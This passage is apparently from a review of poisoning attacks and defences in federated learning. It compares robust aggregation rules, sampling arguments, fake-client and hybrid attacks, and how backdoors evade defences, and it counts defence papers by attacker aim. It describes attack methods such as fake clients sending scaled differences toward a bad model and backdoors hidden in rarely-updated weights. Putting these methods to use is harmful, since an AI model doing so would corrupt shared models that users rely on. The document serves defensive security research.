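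Only FLTrust kept the loss small in all their main tests. Mouri and colleagues object that its root dataset violates the principle that the server holds no client data. The objection is fair on cost and privacy, but it doesn't make the defence less effective.

FLAME's losses conflict with an earlier result. Yang and colleagues report that an untargeted attack based on the 2021 method failed completely against FLAME, MDAM and FLDetector. Mouri and colleagues found that FLAME lost 28 points on CIFAR-10 and 34 on MNIST under Min-Max, which comes from the same 2021 work. The two groups used different networks and their own implementations, and either difference could explain the gap. Until someone reruns both set-ups, the safest reading is that FLAME's resistance to untargeted attacks depends heavily on the details of the experiment.

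### Defences that answer changing attacks

Defenders also reply by improving their methods. Many defences assume that a malicious client misbehaves in every round, but an attacker can behave honestly for a while to gain trust. The number of bad updates then varies from round to round, which upsets any rule that always discards a fixed share. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, designed a defence for this situation. The server must know that at least two particular clients are honest, and it uses them as a reference:

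1. It reduces every update to two numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the two directions in which the updates differ most.
2. It measures the distances between the known honest clients and picks a fairly small one as a radius. A clustering algorithm then groups updates that have enough neighbours within that radius.
3. It keeps the group that contains the reference clients, or failing that the one nearest to them, and removes members too far from any known honest client. It also sets aside isolated updates for a second look.
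4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest group. These work as stepping stones, so that a second round of clustering can connect isolated but honest updates to the group.
5. The server averages the full versions of the real updates in the final group.

On CIFAR-10, with 20 clients of whom up to 60% attacked in any round, EnCAgg kept accuracy at 80.7% under the attack of Baruch and colleagues and 80.4% under Min-Max, compared with 81.6% under no attack. FLTrust fell to about 20%, and the rules that need an honest majority fell to 16 or 17%. Even with only 10% malicious clients, FLTrust reached just 53 to 56% under these two attacks, whereas in the tests by Mouri and colleagues it lost less than nine points with 20% malicious clients. Evidently, a trusted reference does not guarantee a fixed level of protection either.

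When 12 of the 20 clients (60%) are malicious, EnCAgg's advantage is less surprising because its server starts with at least two clients known to be honest. A server could average only the updates from those known clients, but none of the seven rival methods in the test did this. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much EnCAgg's clustering adds to knowing some honest clients in advance.

Zhang and colleagues did attack their own defence, as this view demands. Their adaptive attacker knows the defence's rule and the honest updates. It keeps its update close to an honest one in the two directions that the server examines and puts the damage into the others. Those leave plenty of room, since the paper's own bound on the distance the server does not see grows with the number of weights. Accuracy was still 97.5% with 10% malicious clients and 94.7% with 60%, where FLTrust reached 76.1%.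 These figures must come from MNIST, the easiest of the paper's three datasets, because the model never exceeded about 82% on CIFAR-10 and the paper scores the third task, news recommendation, differently. The adaptive attack more than doubled the error rate on MNIST compared with the Min-Max attack, from 2.2% to 5.3%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one attack by the people who built the defence, on a task where most defences look good.

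### What a failed attack leaves open

A failed attack proves only that this attack doesn't work, and someone else may find one that does. This is true even in the example with ten clients and one weight. Someone who tried every possible value, with all three attackers sending the same one, would find that Krum never returns anything lower than −1.2. But if one attacker sends −1.4 and the other two send −2.1, Krum returns −1.4. The two attackers at −2.1 worsen the score of the honest client at −1.2 and give up their own chance of selection. An exhaustive search over identical updates misses this attack, and nobody can search exhaustively in a network with a million weights.

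Only a proof can show that a defence works against every attacker, and the available proofs cover little. Yang and colleagues tried their general backdoor attack on CRFL, which certifies individual predictions against small triggers. CRFL could not certify a single test image against a trigger larger than 0.0035. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a change of one brightness level in one pixel.

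## The view that deployed systems are already hard to poison

Most of the attacks that beat robust aggregation rules assumed that about 20% of clients were malicious. In a 2022 critical evaluation, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that nobody could take over that share of a real service's clients, and they expect an attacker to control only a tiny share. Because the server samples few clients per round, most rounds would then include no malicious clients, and defences that need little computation, such as norm clipping, can protect the remaining rounds.

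"Back to the Drawing Board" argues that deployed systems are already hard to poison, but its claim covers only untargeted attacks. Two of its four authors worked at Google, which uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, so they had some interest in a reassuring answer. The other two had designed the Min-Max attack a year earlier and had no obvious reason to play attacks down.

### What it costs to control clients

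The realistic limits, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, are 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. These figures come from surveys and discussions among experts, so they are informed guesses rather than measurements of real attacks. The limit for model poisoning is lower because of the cost of taking over devices.

An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock their software, rent a botnet (a network of hijacked devices), or hide malicious code in a popular app. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and 20% would cost $5 billion. The attacker would also have to evade anti-malware software and might need engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes.

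Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with this much control over so many phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. That is a good argument about criminals, but a government or a competitor might want the damage itself, and $2.5 million would not stop either. An insider at the company behind an app might reach at least 10% of clients, but would probably control the server as well, and then no aggregation rule would help.

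### Why most rounds contain no attacker

If a share $p$ of a very large population is malicious and the server draws $n$ clients at random, the chance that a round contains at least one malicious client is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With 50 clients and a share of 0.1%, this is $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or 4.9%. The table compares this figure with those for other shares and for a much larger round.

| Malicious share | Average number in a round of 50 | Chance of at least one in 50 | Chance of at least one in 5,000 |
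|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | 4.9% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39.5% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 10 | 99.999% | Almost 100% |

If attackers control 20% of clients and the server samples 50 clients per round, only about one round in 70,000 has no attacker. An experiment that assumes 20% therefore tests a server under nearly constant attack. At 0.1%, about 95% of rounds have no attacker, and honest clients can repair the damage during those rounds.

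The protection depends on how many clients the server draws, not on what fraction of the population they make up. Shejwalkar and colleagues drew 25 or 50 clients per round in their experiments, but they say real rounds can include up to 5,000. If attackers made up 0.1% of clients, a round of 5,000 would contain about five of them. That is well within the limits of the aggregation rules discussed earlier, but plain averaging could not withstand them.

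Even with small rounds, an attacker will probably take part eventually. Over 500 rounds of 50 clients, the server makes 25,000 selections. If 0.01% of clients are malicious, the chance that it selects at least one of them is $1 - 0.9999^{25{,}000}$, or about 92%. Sampling therefore gives poor protection against an attack that needs only one round, though it works well against attacks that need many.

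### What the 2022 tests measured

Shejwalkar and colleagues ran their tests on two image datasets and on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes. The table shows the accuracy they reported with plain averaging.

| Dataset | Clients | Drawn per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
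| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper is inconsistent about FEMNIST. These figures, from its introduction, imply a loss of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning, but the results section gives losses of about 5 and 2 points respectively. The CIFAR-10 figure for model poisoning is also hard to interpret, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. Presumably attackers appeared at that average rate rather than as a fixed group.

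Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude from these results that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice. This seems too generous, because they treat a loss of a few points as serious damage, and two of the losses in the table are nine or ten points.

Their way of measuring accuracy also favours plain averaging. A model poisoner facing no defence can multiply its update by as much as $10^{20}$, so training stops making progress as soon as the server selects one. But the reported figure is the model's highest accuracy at any point in training, so it largely reflects what the model learned before then. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server selects 50 clients per round, it first selects an attacker after about 200 rounds on average. An operator who doesn't test every version and keep the best one could end up with a useless final model.

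The case is much stronger for servers with some defence. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, none of the attacks reduced accuracy by more than about one point on any dataset at the realistic shares. In most settings the drop stayed below one point even when 1% of clients were malicious. To see whether small errors would accumulate, Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran 5,000 rounds with model poisoners making up 0.1% of clients, ten times their realistic maximum. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and accuracy with norm clipping fell by less than five points.

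Clipping needed the least computation of these defences because the server only has to measure the length of each update. In a round of 5,000 clients, Multi-Krum would need about 12.5 million comparisons between updates, each of which may have a million entries or more. Some defences also reduce accuracy when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10 without an attack, clipping and the trimmed mean matched the plain average at 86.6%, but Bulyan reached 81.1%, CRFL 64.1% and Krum only 46.9%. Installing Krum to guard against a rare attack would therefore damage the model more than most attackers could.

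An even simpler remedy for data poisoning is to limit how much data each client can train on. In the main tests, each malicious client could train on up to 50,000 mislabelled images, while the average CIFAR-10 client had 50 images. With a limit of 100 times the average, data poisoning had a negligible effect on all the robust rules tested at realistic shares of malicious clients. The app can enforce this limit itself, because a data poisoner hasn't broken into it.

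### A test with 300,000 clients

In a larger test in 2025, Khan and colleagues trained a small language model on Stack Overflow posts, with each of the 342,477 users as a client. In each of 1,500 rounds, the server drew 50 users and took a plain average of their updates. When 20% of clients were malicious and used the 2020 attack of Fang and colleagues, they damaged the model considerably. But Khan and colleagues consider it impractical to take over that many clients, which would mean 60,000 devices when they round the population to 300,000.

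The damage disappeared with fewer attackers. Khan and colleagues say that plain averaging was unaffected when attackers made up less than 5% of devices, but also that the attack had 0% impact below 2%. Both can be true if the damage between 2% and 5% was too small for them to count. The safer figure to quote is 2%, or about 6,000 devices.

Sampling can't explain this result, because when 2% of clients are attackers, a round of 50 contains at least one attacker 64% of the time, and with plain averaging a single attacker could in principle set the average to any value. The attack probably failed partly because of two features of the experiment. Its updates may have been fairly modest, and the server applied the average with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the updates, so an enormous update doesn't produce an equally large step. The test shows that one strong attack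 fails in a large and realistic federation, but not that plain averaging would withstand the crude attack with a factor of $10^{20}$, which stopped training in the 2022 experiments.

### When fake clients are cheap

The cost argument assumes that an attacker has to take over real devices. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reply that it can create fake ones instead. Free emulators let one computer imitate many Android phones, and the attacker has full control of each of them. The fake clients have no real data, but they do receive the shared model, and the attack needs nothing else:

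1. The attacker picks a bad model $w'$ of the same design, such as one with random weights.
2. In each round, every fake client subtracts the current shared model from it and sends the difference multiplied by a large number: $\lambda(w' - w_t)$.

Because $w'$ stays the same, the attack always pulls the model towards the same place, whereas random errors would largely cancel out over many rounds. This consistency helps the attack against the trimmed mean. Suppose ten honest clients send the values 1 to 10, whose mean is 5.5, and a fake client sends −1,000. The server drops the −1,000, but it also drops the 10 from the other end and returns 5. Small errors like this add up when they go in the same direction every round.

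Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 honest clients. Adding ten fake clients reduced the accuracy of plain averaging to that of random guessing. Adding 100 lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy on Purchase by 32 points, even though the server knew how many clients were fake, and adding 250 lowered it by 49 points. Drawing only 1% of clients per round made little difference, because about one in eleven of the clients drawn was still fake. With both norm clipping and the trimmed mean, the best accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was 68%, compared with 85% without an attack or clipping. A tighter clipping limit reduced the attack's effect but also removed too much of what honest clients had learned.

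These results don't contradict the 2022 evaluation, since 100 fakes among 1,100 clients is 9%, about 90 times the maximum share it considers for data poisoning and 900 times the maximum for model poisoning. The disagreement is about whether an attacker can reach such a share. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) tries to estimate what that would cost. Houmansadr also co-wrote the 2022 evaluation. The paper assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred runs the targeted app. An attacker who needs 100 real clients therefore has to buy 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 100 fake clients cost $100.

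They also propose a hybrid attack. The attacker takes over a few real clients and trains an image generator on their data. The fake clients then use the generated images to compute convincing updates. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when the server uses the median and 20% of clients are malicious.

| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 real, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
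| 5 real, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 real | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Hijacking a single client made the attack almost as strong as hijacking 200, even though that client had no images for three of the ten classes. The differences were smaller under norm clipping with 10% malicious clients, where accuracy was 52.5% with only fake clients, 49.5% with one real client among them, and 41.7% when all were real.

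The dollar amounts are only as reliable as the assumed price, but the ratio matters more, and it depends on how easily a fake client can join. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that systems such as Gboard and Siri keep out large numbers of fake clients, but they worry more about apps built on insecure platforms and about training on social-network accounts, many of which may be fake. Shejwalkar and colleagues answer that a company whose service admits millions of fake accounts should fix that before it deploys federated learning. This is sound advice, but it means the large services are safe partly because they check devices and accounts. A smaller operator that copies their aggregation rule without those checks doesn't get the same protection. As *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* observed in 2018, when every client has equal influence, enough fake ones can outweigh any number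 of honest ones.

### Hospitals and banks

Client sampling does not protect a cross-silo federation, because every member takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues dismiss model poisoning in such federations because an outsider would have to break into a professionally maintained system and stay inside it throughout training, and a dishonest member would risk a lawsuit or criminal charges. They therefore test only data poisoning by the institutions' own customers or patients. In a simulation with 50 institutions, these attacks had no effect even with plain averaging, whether the malicious users were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions.

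The simulation is reassuring about bad customers, but the argument about bad institutions is weaker. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves cite competing banks as clients that don't trust each other. A bank that wants to harm its rivals' model doesn't have to break in, and poor training results are hard to trace to one member when nobody else can see its data. The argument about staying inside a system for a long time also applies mainly to slow, untargeted attacks, because an intruder who wants to plant a backdoor may need only one round. One institution also makes up so much of a small federation that the conditions are much closer to those in the attack literature than to Gboard's.

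### When one attacker is enough

Cao and Gong also object to judging security by the average case, because an attacker selected near the end of training, though unlikely, can ruin a model that uses plain averaging. If attackers control 0.01% of clients and each round selects 50, there is about a 5% chance that at least one is selected in the last ten rounds. The operator would notice the collapse, though, and could return to an earlier model.

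A backdoor gives no such warning, and in the model-replacement experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a single attacker selected only once could insert one. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) describes an early digit-recognition experiment in which two fake clients made the model read ones as sevens. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that simple label flipping can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, while untargeted label flipping has no effect even on an undefended federation.

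Clipping makes an attack with a single selection much harder, though. With 50 clients per round, one selected attacker can shift the model by at most a fiftieth of the clipping limit. An attacker with 0.01% of clients can expect two or three selections in 500 rounds, for a total shift of at most about a twentieth of the limit. The rare-input backdoors of Wang and colleagues did get past clipping, but with one attack every ten rounds. A model poisoner with 0.01% of clients would be selected about once in 200 rounds, and a data poisoner with 0.1% about once in 20. Those experiments are therefore fairly close to realistic conditions for data poisoning, but not for model poisoning.

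### Which attacks deserve the effort

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted attacks because they consider them the greater threat to deployed services. But their results suggest that further research on these attacks would bring little benefit to a large service that checks its clients well. Clipping updates, limiting each client's data, and testing the accuracy of every new version already reduce the loss of accuracy to about one percentage point. Backdoors are the more open problem for such a service, because the attacker's clients need to be selected fewer times and the accuracy test doesn't catch them.

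The priorities are different for a group of ten hospitals, or for an app that anyone can join with an emulator. An attacker in these settings can plausibly supply 10% or more of the updates in every round, so untargeted attacks remain a serious threat and the stronger aggregation rules may be worth their drawbacks. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* acknowledges the view that researchers have overstated the severity of attacks, but finds that none of the existing defences it examined works in every case when the server knows neither the attack method nor the number of attackers. The paper assumes that attackers can see all the clients' data, which is unrealistic for phones. Its assumption about what the server doesn't know is realistic almost everywhere, and an operator who assumes a malicious share of 0.1% usually cannot check that figure.

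## Do most defences really address only targeted attacks?

Most defences do not address only targeted attacks, at least among the 50 papers whose experiments Khan and colleagues tabulate. Fifteen of those papers tested defences only on targeted attacks, and twice as many tested them only on untargeted attacks or plain label flipping. The claim is nearly true in some parts of the literature, however, and someone who reads mainly those parts could easily assume that it holds for the rest.

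A defence may be said to "address" an attack because its designers had the attack in mind, because they tested the defence on it, or because the defence stops it. A table of experiments shows only whether they tested it. A rule counted here as a defence against untargeted attacks may also stop backdoors, and many of the tests used weak attacks, so the count measures what researchers paid attention to rather than how much protection they achieved.

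### Fifty papers sorted by the attacks they tested

Khan and colleagues report how often each kind of attack appears in the 50 papers, but they don't sort the papers by the attacker's aim. The totals below are therefore this reference's own count, made from their list under four rules:

1. Random noise, flipped signs or bits, and the attacks that hide inside the honest spread or push against the honest gradient are untargeted.
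2. Backdoors are targeted. So is an attack by Bhagoji and colleagues that makes the model misclassify chosen inputs while keeping its overall accuracy.
3. Where the table says only "specific attack", the aim of that paper's own attack decides. This makes the Bulyan and geometric-median papers untargeted.
4. Plain label flipping takes the same class as the other attacks in the paper. If a paper tested nothing else, it counts as untargeted.

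Under these rules, 30 papers tested only untargeted attacks, 15 tested only targeted ones, four tested both, and one tested neither. The last paper presents a certified defence that trains models on different groups of clients and takes a vote among the models. It relies on a proof, so the table lists no attack for it.

The fourth rule needs the most judgement, because label flipping can be used for either aim and the table usually doesn't record which. It does for one paper, Auror, which therefore counts as targeted throughout. Of the 30 papers in the untargeted group, 12 used label flipping alongside other attacks and two used only label flipping. Five of the 15 in the targeted group used both label flipping and backdoors. The next table shows the results under other rules.

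| Treatment of plain label flipping | Untargeted only | Targeted only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the paper's other attacks | 30 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Always untargeted | 30 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Always targeted | 16 | 17 | 16 | 1 |
| Ignored | 28 | 15 | 4 | 3 |

The claim would be true if at least 26 of the 50 papers had tested only targeted attacks, but at most 17 did. The count reaches 17 only if every unspecified label flip is treated as targeted, including those in papers that otherwise tested only noise and reversed gradients. Counted this way, 33 papers tested at least one targeted attack, so most defences would address targeted attacks. Most would still not address only targeted attacks, because 32 of the 50 papers tested at least one untargeted attack.

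The opposite claim, that most defences address only untargeted attacks, is less certain than it appears from the first row. It holds under three of the four rules but clearly fails under the other, where the number of untargeted-only papers falls from 30 to 16.

### What errors in the table could change

The table may leave out some attacks that a paper tested. The entry for FLDetector lists only Fang and colleagues' untargeted attack from 2020, but *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) marks FLDetector as robust to both targeted and untargeted attacks, which suggests that somebody had tested it on targeted attacks too. The entries for FLTrust and Sageflow, which both use a small dataset on the server, also list no backdoor and are worth checking against the original papers. If all three defences had been tested on a targeted attack, the main count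 would become 27 untargeted only, 15 targeted only, seven both and one neither.

Omissions of this kind can't make the claim true. Adding a missing attack to a paper that tested only untargeted attacks moves it to the "both" column. The only papers that could join the targeted-only group are those with no attack listed and those whose only attack is plain label flipping. Even if all of them had also tested a backdoor, the group would have at most 18 papers under any of the four rules. The majority of untargeted-only papers is less certain, since five omissions would be enough to end it.

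Two of the table's entries may also be wrong. The table lists a backdoor as the only attack for a paper with "Untargeted poisoning attack detection" in its title, which is probably a mistake. The paper by Bhagoji and colleagues is mainly about an attack, so it arguably doesn't belong in a list of defences. Moving the first to the untargeted group and removing the second leaves 49 papers, of which 31 tested only untargeted attacks and 13 only targeted ones.

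The choice of papers is a bigger worry. Khan and colleagues chose 50 papers that they describe as top-tier, not a random sample. They also focus on untargeted attacks in their own experiments because they consider them stronger, and this may have influenced which papers they included. So the table shows only that the claim is false for a large set of prominent papers.

Nearly all of those papers date from 2016 to 2022, so the count is weak evidence about more recent work. The papers show no obvious shift towards targeted attacks by the end of that period. Of ten papers from 2022, six tested only untargeted attacks, three only targeted ones, and one both, which is close to the overall split. Researchers have worked on both classes since then. *FedGraM* (2025) and *EnCAgg* (2026) test their defences on untargeted attacks, while *FedSurrogate* (2026) is about backdoors. But these examples don't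 establish a proportion. If 21 more papers were added to the count and all of them tested only targeted attacks, such papers would be in the majority, and the field has surely published more than 21 papers on defences since 2022.

### Two literatures with different habits

The overall count combines two very different groups of papers. In 20 of the 50, each client sends a single gradient per round, as is usual in the older field of distributed learning, where a company might split one training job among many of its own machines and worry that some will fail. Nearly all the other 30 use Federated Averaging.

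| Papers | Untargeted only | Targeted only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 30 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Single gradients (20) | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Other training methods (30) | 12 | 13 | 4 | 1 |
| No "Byzantine" in the title (31) | 13 | 15 | 2 | 1 |

All but two of the papers that use single gradients are about untargeted attacks. The exceptions are Auror and the paper whose title contradicts its entry. Among the other 30 papers, the targeted group has one more paper than the untargeted group. If every plain label flip counts as targeted, 14 of these 30 papers tested only targeted attacks, still two short of a majority, and six tested only untargeted ones.

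This division makes sense given what researchers in each field worry about. A faulty machine sends noise or nothing useful, not updates designed to make a model read sevens as ones. Researchers who prove that training converges also need to consider attacks that could prevent convergence, and a backdoor normally doesn't. Someone who builds a keyboard or a face-recognition lock for the public has more reason to think about an attacker who wants a particular error.

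The last row of the table leaves out papers with "Byzantine" or "Byzantium" in their full titles, which a reader might miss if they didn't connect the word with poisoning. At least 19 of the 50 papers are in this group. Seventeen of them tested only untargeted attacks or label flipping, and the other two, TDFL and Siren, also tested a targeted attack. Without these 19 papers, there is no longer a majority for untargeted attacks. Of the remaining 31 papers, 15 tested only targeted attacks, one short of a majority, and 13 tested only untargeted ones. If every plain label flip counts as targeted, the 15 papers become 17, and the claim that most defences address only targeted attacks is true of this group.

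A literature search can unintentionally leave out such papers. Raj and colleagues searched for work from 2017 to 2026 with terms such as "Robust FL", "Robust Aggregation", "FL Attacks" and "FL Security". Their published list of terms doesn't include "Byzantine" or "distributed learning". They do discuss Krum, the trimmed mean and other Byzantine-robust rules, but a reader who used the same terms and looked only at the first results might miss that literature altogether.

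### How surveys divide the defences

Zhang and colleagues' survey includes a summary table that rates 19 defences for robustness to targeted attacks and to the "Byzantine problem", which in their terms includes untargeted attacks. The table marks ten as robust only to the Byzantine problem, three only to targeted attacks, and six to both. The three marked only for targeted attacks are norm clipping with noise, CRFL, and BaFFLe, in which clients check the new model against their own data.

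This agrees with the larger count but doesn't independently confirm it, because at least ten of the 19 defences are also in the list of 50. The two tables match on eight of those ten. They differ on FLDetector, as described above, and on FoolsGold, which is listed under label flipping and backdoors in one table and as robust to both classes of attack in the other. FoolsGold was designed for fake clients that work together, and Zhang and colleagues note that such clients can either plant a backdoor or ruin the whole model.

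Their table also makes it hard to tell what a defence can do, because a cross means "not supported or not studied". FLTrust has a cross for targeted attacks, but it greatly weakened backdoors in experiments by Lian and colleagues, so the cross can't mean that it gives no protection. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that robust aggregation and Byzantine detection can resist backdoors to some extent, although their table has crosses for Krum, Bulyan and the median.

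Other surveys avoid the question by sorting defences differently. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues divide attacks into categories but don't divide defences the same way, because some defences work against more than one category. They group defences by whether they act at the client, at the server or in the communication channel, and note which attacks each can resist. Raj and colleagues give the same reason for grouping defences by what they protect, such as the training data or the global model. *Defending federated learning against adversarial attacks* (2026), a systematic review of peer-reviewed work from 2023 to 2025, groups defences by technique, such as robust aggregation, anomaly detection and adversarial training.

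All these schemes are reasonable, since an operator has to decide where to install a defence as well as what it should stop. But they make it hard to check a claim about the attacker's aim, because a heading such as "robust aggregation" can include both a median tested on random noise and a clipping rule tested on backdoors.

Raj and colleagues report that the most studied attacks are backdoors, model poisoning and data poisoning. But model poisoning and data poisoning can be targeted or untargeted, so readers could easily misread this list as showing which aim gets more attention. The many papers on model poisoning include most of the untargeted attacks that defeated Krum and the trimmed mean.

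### Where the claim comes from

The published statements closest to this claim are narrower. *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning* states that "research directions on targeted data poisoning attacks are dominant". That sentence is about attacks, not defences, and covers only attackers who corrupt training data. The same passage reports that Byzantine attacks mainly aim to degrade the model, and that Krum and the trimmed mean were designed to resist untargeted attackers. Dropping "data poisoning" from the quotation, or replacing "attacks" with "defences", would make it contradict the rest of the passage.

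Definitions can produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues introduce data poisoning with an attacker who wants the model to misclassify a target label, and their example is relabelling every apple as a banana. By that definition, any defence against data poisoning is a defence against a targeted attack. They also introduce Byzantine faults as occurring in addition to model poisoning, though they later treat untargeted attacks as part of the Byzantine problem. A reader who looks up "poisoning" and skips "Byzantine" would therefore find mostly targeted attacks, even though the survey's table lists more defences against untargeted ones.

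Another narrow version is about defences that run on clients' devices, which *Fabricated Flips* says researchers have shown to work only against targeted attacks. The 50 papers allow only a weak check, because most of the defences run on the server. Khan and colleagues give three examples of defences that act during local training:

- FLIP, which its designers tested only on backdoors.
- Ditto, which gives each client a personal model and limits how far the shared model can influence it. Its tests covered label flipping, random noise and backdoors.
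- Cronus, in which clients send predictions instead of weights. Its tests covered label flipping and the untargeted attack of Baruch and colleagues.

Two of the three defences were therefore tested against untargeted attacks, which shows that researchers have tried to use client-side defences against them. This doesn't refute *Fabricated Flips*, because testing a defence against an attack doesn't mean that it worked, and three examples are too few to describe a whole class of defences.

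The idea that untargeted attacks are easier to detect probably also contributes to the claim. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues call these attacks "inherently less stealthy", although they add that honest clients with unusual data can look much the same. Someone who forgets that caveat may think that untargeted attacks are a solved problem and only targeted attacks still need defences.

If researchers had solved the problem of untargeted attacks, that would be a reason to expect more new research on targeted ones. It would not show that most existing defences address targeted attacks, because the solution would consist of defences against untargeted attacks, and any count would have to include them.

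## Does a defence built for one class of attack work against the other?

A defence can stop attacks that its designers never tested, so the number of papers on each class of attack doesn't measure how much protection exists against it. Robust aggregation rules often block crude backdoors but let disguised ones through. Backdoor defences that limit or compare updates also hinder untargeted attacks, at least to some extent, but those that look for traces of a backdoor in the finished model do not.

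### How a backdoor gets through robust aggregation

A hypothetical model has two weights. The task weight multiplies an ordinary feature of the input, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The trigger weight multiplies a feature that is just noise between −0.05 and 0.05 in ordinary inputs, but that the attacker's trigger sets to 1. The model adds the two products and outputs "positive" if the sum is above zero.

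Late in training, the task weight has settled at 2 and the trigger weight is 0. A negative input with the trigger scores −2, so the model classifies it correctly. If the trigger weight rose above 2, the score would become positive and the model would give the attacker's answer. The scores of ordinary inputs would change by only about 0.1, too little to change any answer, so accuracy would stay the same.

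Four honest clients and one attacker send these updates:

| Client | Task weight | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|
| Honest A | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Honest B | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Honest C | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Honest D | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Attacker | 0 | 0.2 |

Both of the attacker's numbers lie within the honest range. The next table shows how each rule handles the five updates, and how many rounds the backdoor would need if every round were like this one.

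| Rule | Change in task weight | Change in trigger weight | Rounds until the backdoor works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0 | 0.04 | 51 |
| Trimmed mean | 0 | 0.067 | 31 |
| Median | 0 | 0.1 | 21 |
| Krum | 0 | 0.2 | 11 |

Krum does worst because the attacker's update has the lowest score of the five, 0.06, and Krum adopts it whole. The plain average looks best here only because the attacker is sending a smaller change than it could. Without a robust rule, the attacker could send 11 for the trigger weight and reach its goal in one round.

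A better rule would not be guaranteed to prevent this. With one attacker among five clients, no rule can guarantee a squared error below a third of the spread among the honest clients. That spread is 0.05, so the limit is about 0.017, and the median's squared error is already below it at 0.01.

The same small push does less harm to the task weight. If an attacker moves that weight away from 2, the honest clients' errors rise and their next updates pull it back, so the drift stops once these corrections outweigh the attack. Their updates barely correct the trigger weight, because their data hardly involve it. A rule can therefore give the same mathematical guarantee for both weights and still protect ordinary accuracy much better than it prevents a backdoor.

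The attack does depend on some variation among the honest updates. If all four honest clients sent exactly 0 for the trigger weight, the median would be 0 and the attack would fail. In a large network, though, honest updates are rarely exactly 0 on any weight. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* describes an attack called Neurotoxin, in which the attackers obtain honest updates, find the weights that honest clients change least, and confine the backdoor to those.

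### Robust rules tested on backdoors

Nguyen and colleagues tested Krum against a backdoored model that the attacker had trained to resemble an honest one. On Reddit comments, CIFAR-10 and network traffic from household devices, Krum never selected an honest model. As in the example with two weights, Krum selects an update that is close to many others.

Lian and colleagues got a very different result with Multi-Krum, which held backdoor success on CIFAR-10 to 9.4% against attackers who did not try to disguise their updates. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that Krum stopped their image backdoor only when the attackers left their updates undisguised. Disguise therefore seems to matter more than whether the attack is targeted.

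Plain label flipping from one class to another is usually easier to stop than a disguised backdoor, but attackers can strengthen it too. In *Partner in Crime*, Sun, Sugrim and colleagues (2024) added a preparatory stage to label-flipping attacks, which raised their success rate by 13% to 95% under Krum and Multi-Krum, by 3% to 49% under the median, and by 3% to 64% under FLAME. These increases are relative, so a 95% rise would turn a success rate of 10% into 19.5%. Attackers can therefore improve their results against these defences, but the relative increases don't measure how often the strengthened attacks succeed.

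A rule that compares updates with trusted data has a better record. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) tested one such rule, FLTrust, against two targeted attacks. Malicious clients either relabelled images of circles as donuts or added a trigger meant to make any image be classified as a donut.

| Attack | Data poisoned | Success, plain average | Success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 64.3% of circle images | 12.6% | 0.8% |
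| Backdoor | 6.8% of all images | 21.9% | 1.8% |

Main-task accuracy was slightly higher with FLTrust in both cases. However, the attacks were fairly weak. Even with nearly two thirds of the circle images relabelled, the model trained with plain averaging classified only about one circle in eight as a donut.

FLTrust can also fail to block a backdoor when the malicious update helps with the main task. Suppose the server's reference update and four honest updates are all (1, 0), where the entries are the changes to the task weight and the trigger weight. The attacker sends (1, 1). FLTrust shortens this update to length 1 and gives it a trust score of 0.71, the cosine of its 45-degree angle to the reference. The combined update is about (0.96, 0.11), compared with (1, 0.2) under plain averaging. This roughly halves the backdoor's progress, but the trigger weight still rises in every round.

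### Backdoor defences tested on untargeted attacks

Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME mainly to stop backdoors and assumed that a server could catch untargeted attacks by other means. In an appendix, they also tested it against an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10. The attack reduced accuracy from 92.16% to 46.72% without the defence, but only to 91.31% with FLAME. They explain that an untargeted attacker, like a backdoor attacker, must choose between doing more harm and being harder to detect.

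FLAME's filter is strict, which helps against this kind of attack. Only 22% of the models it discarded in the Reddit test and 24% in the CIFAR-10 test were poisoned, and the rest came from honest clients. A filter this strict will catch most crude attacks of either class, but it can also remove clients with unusual data.

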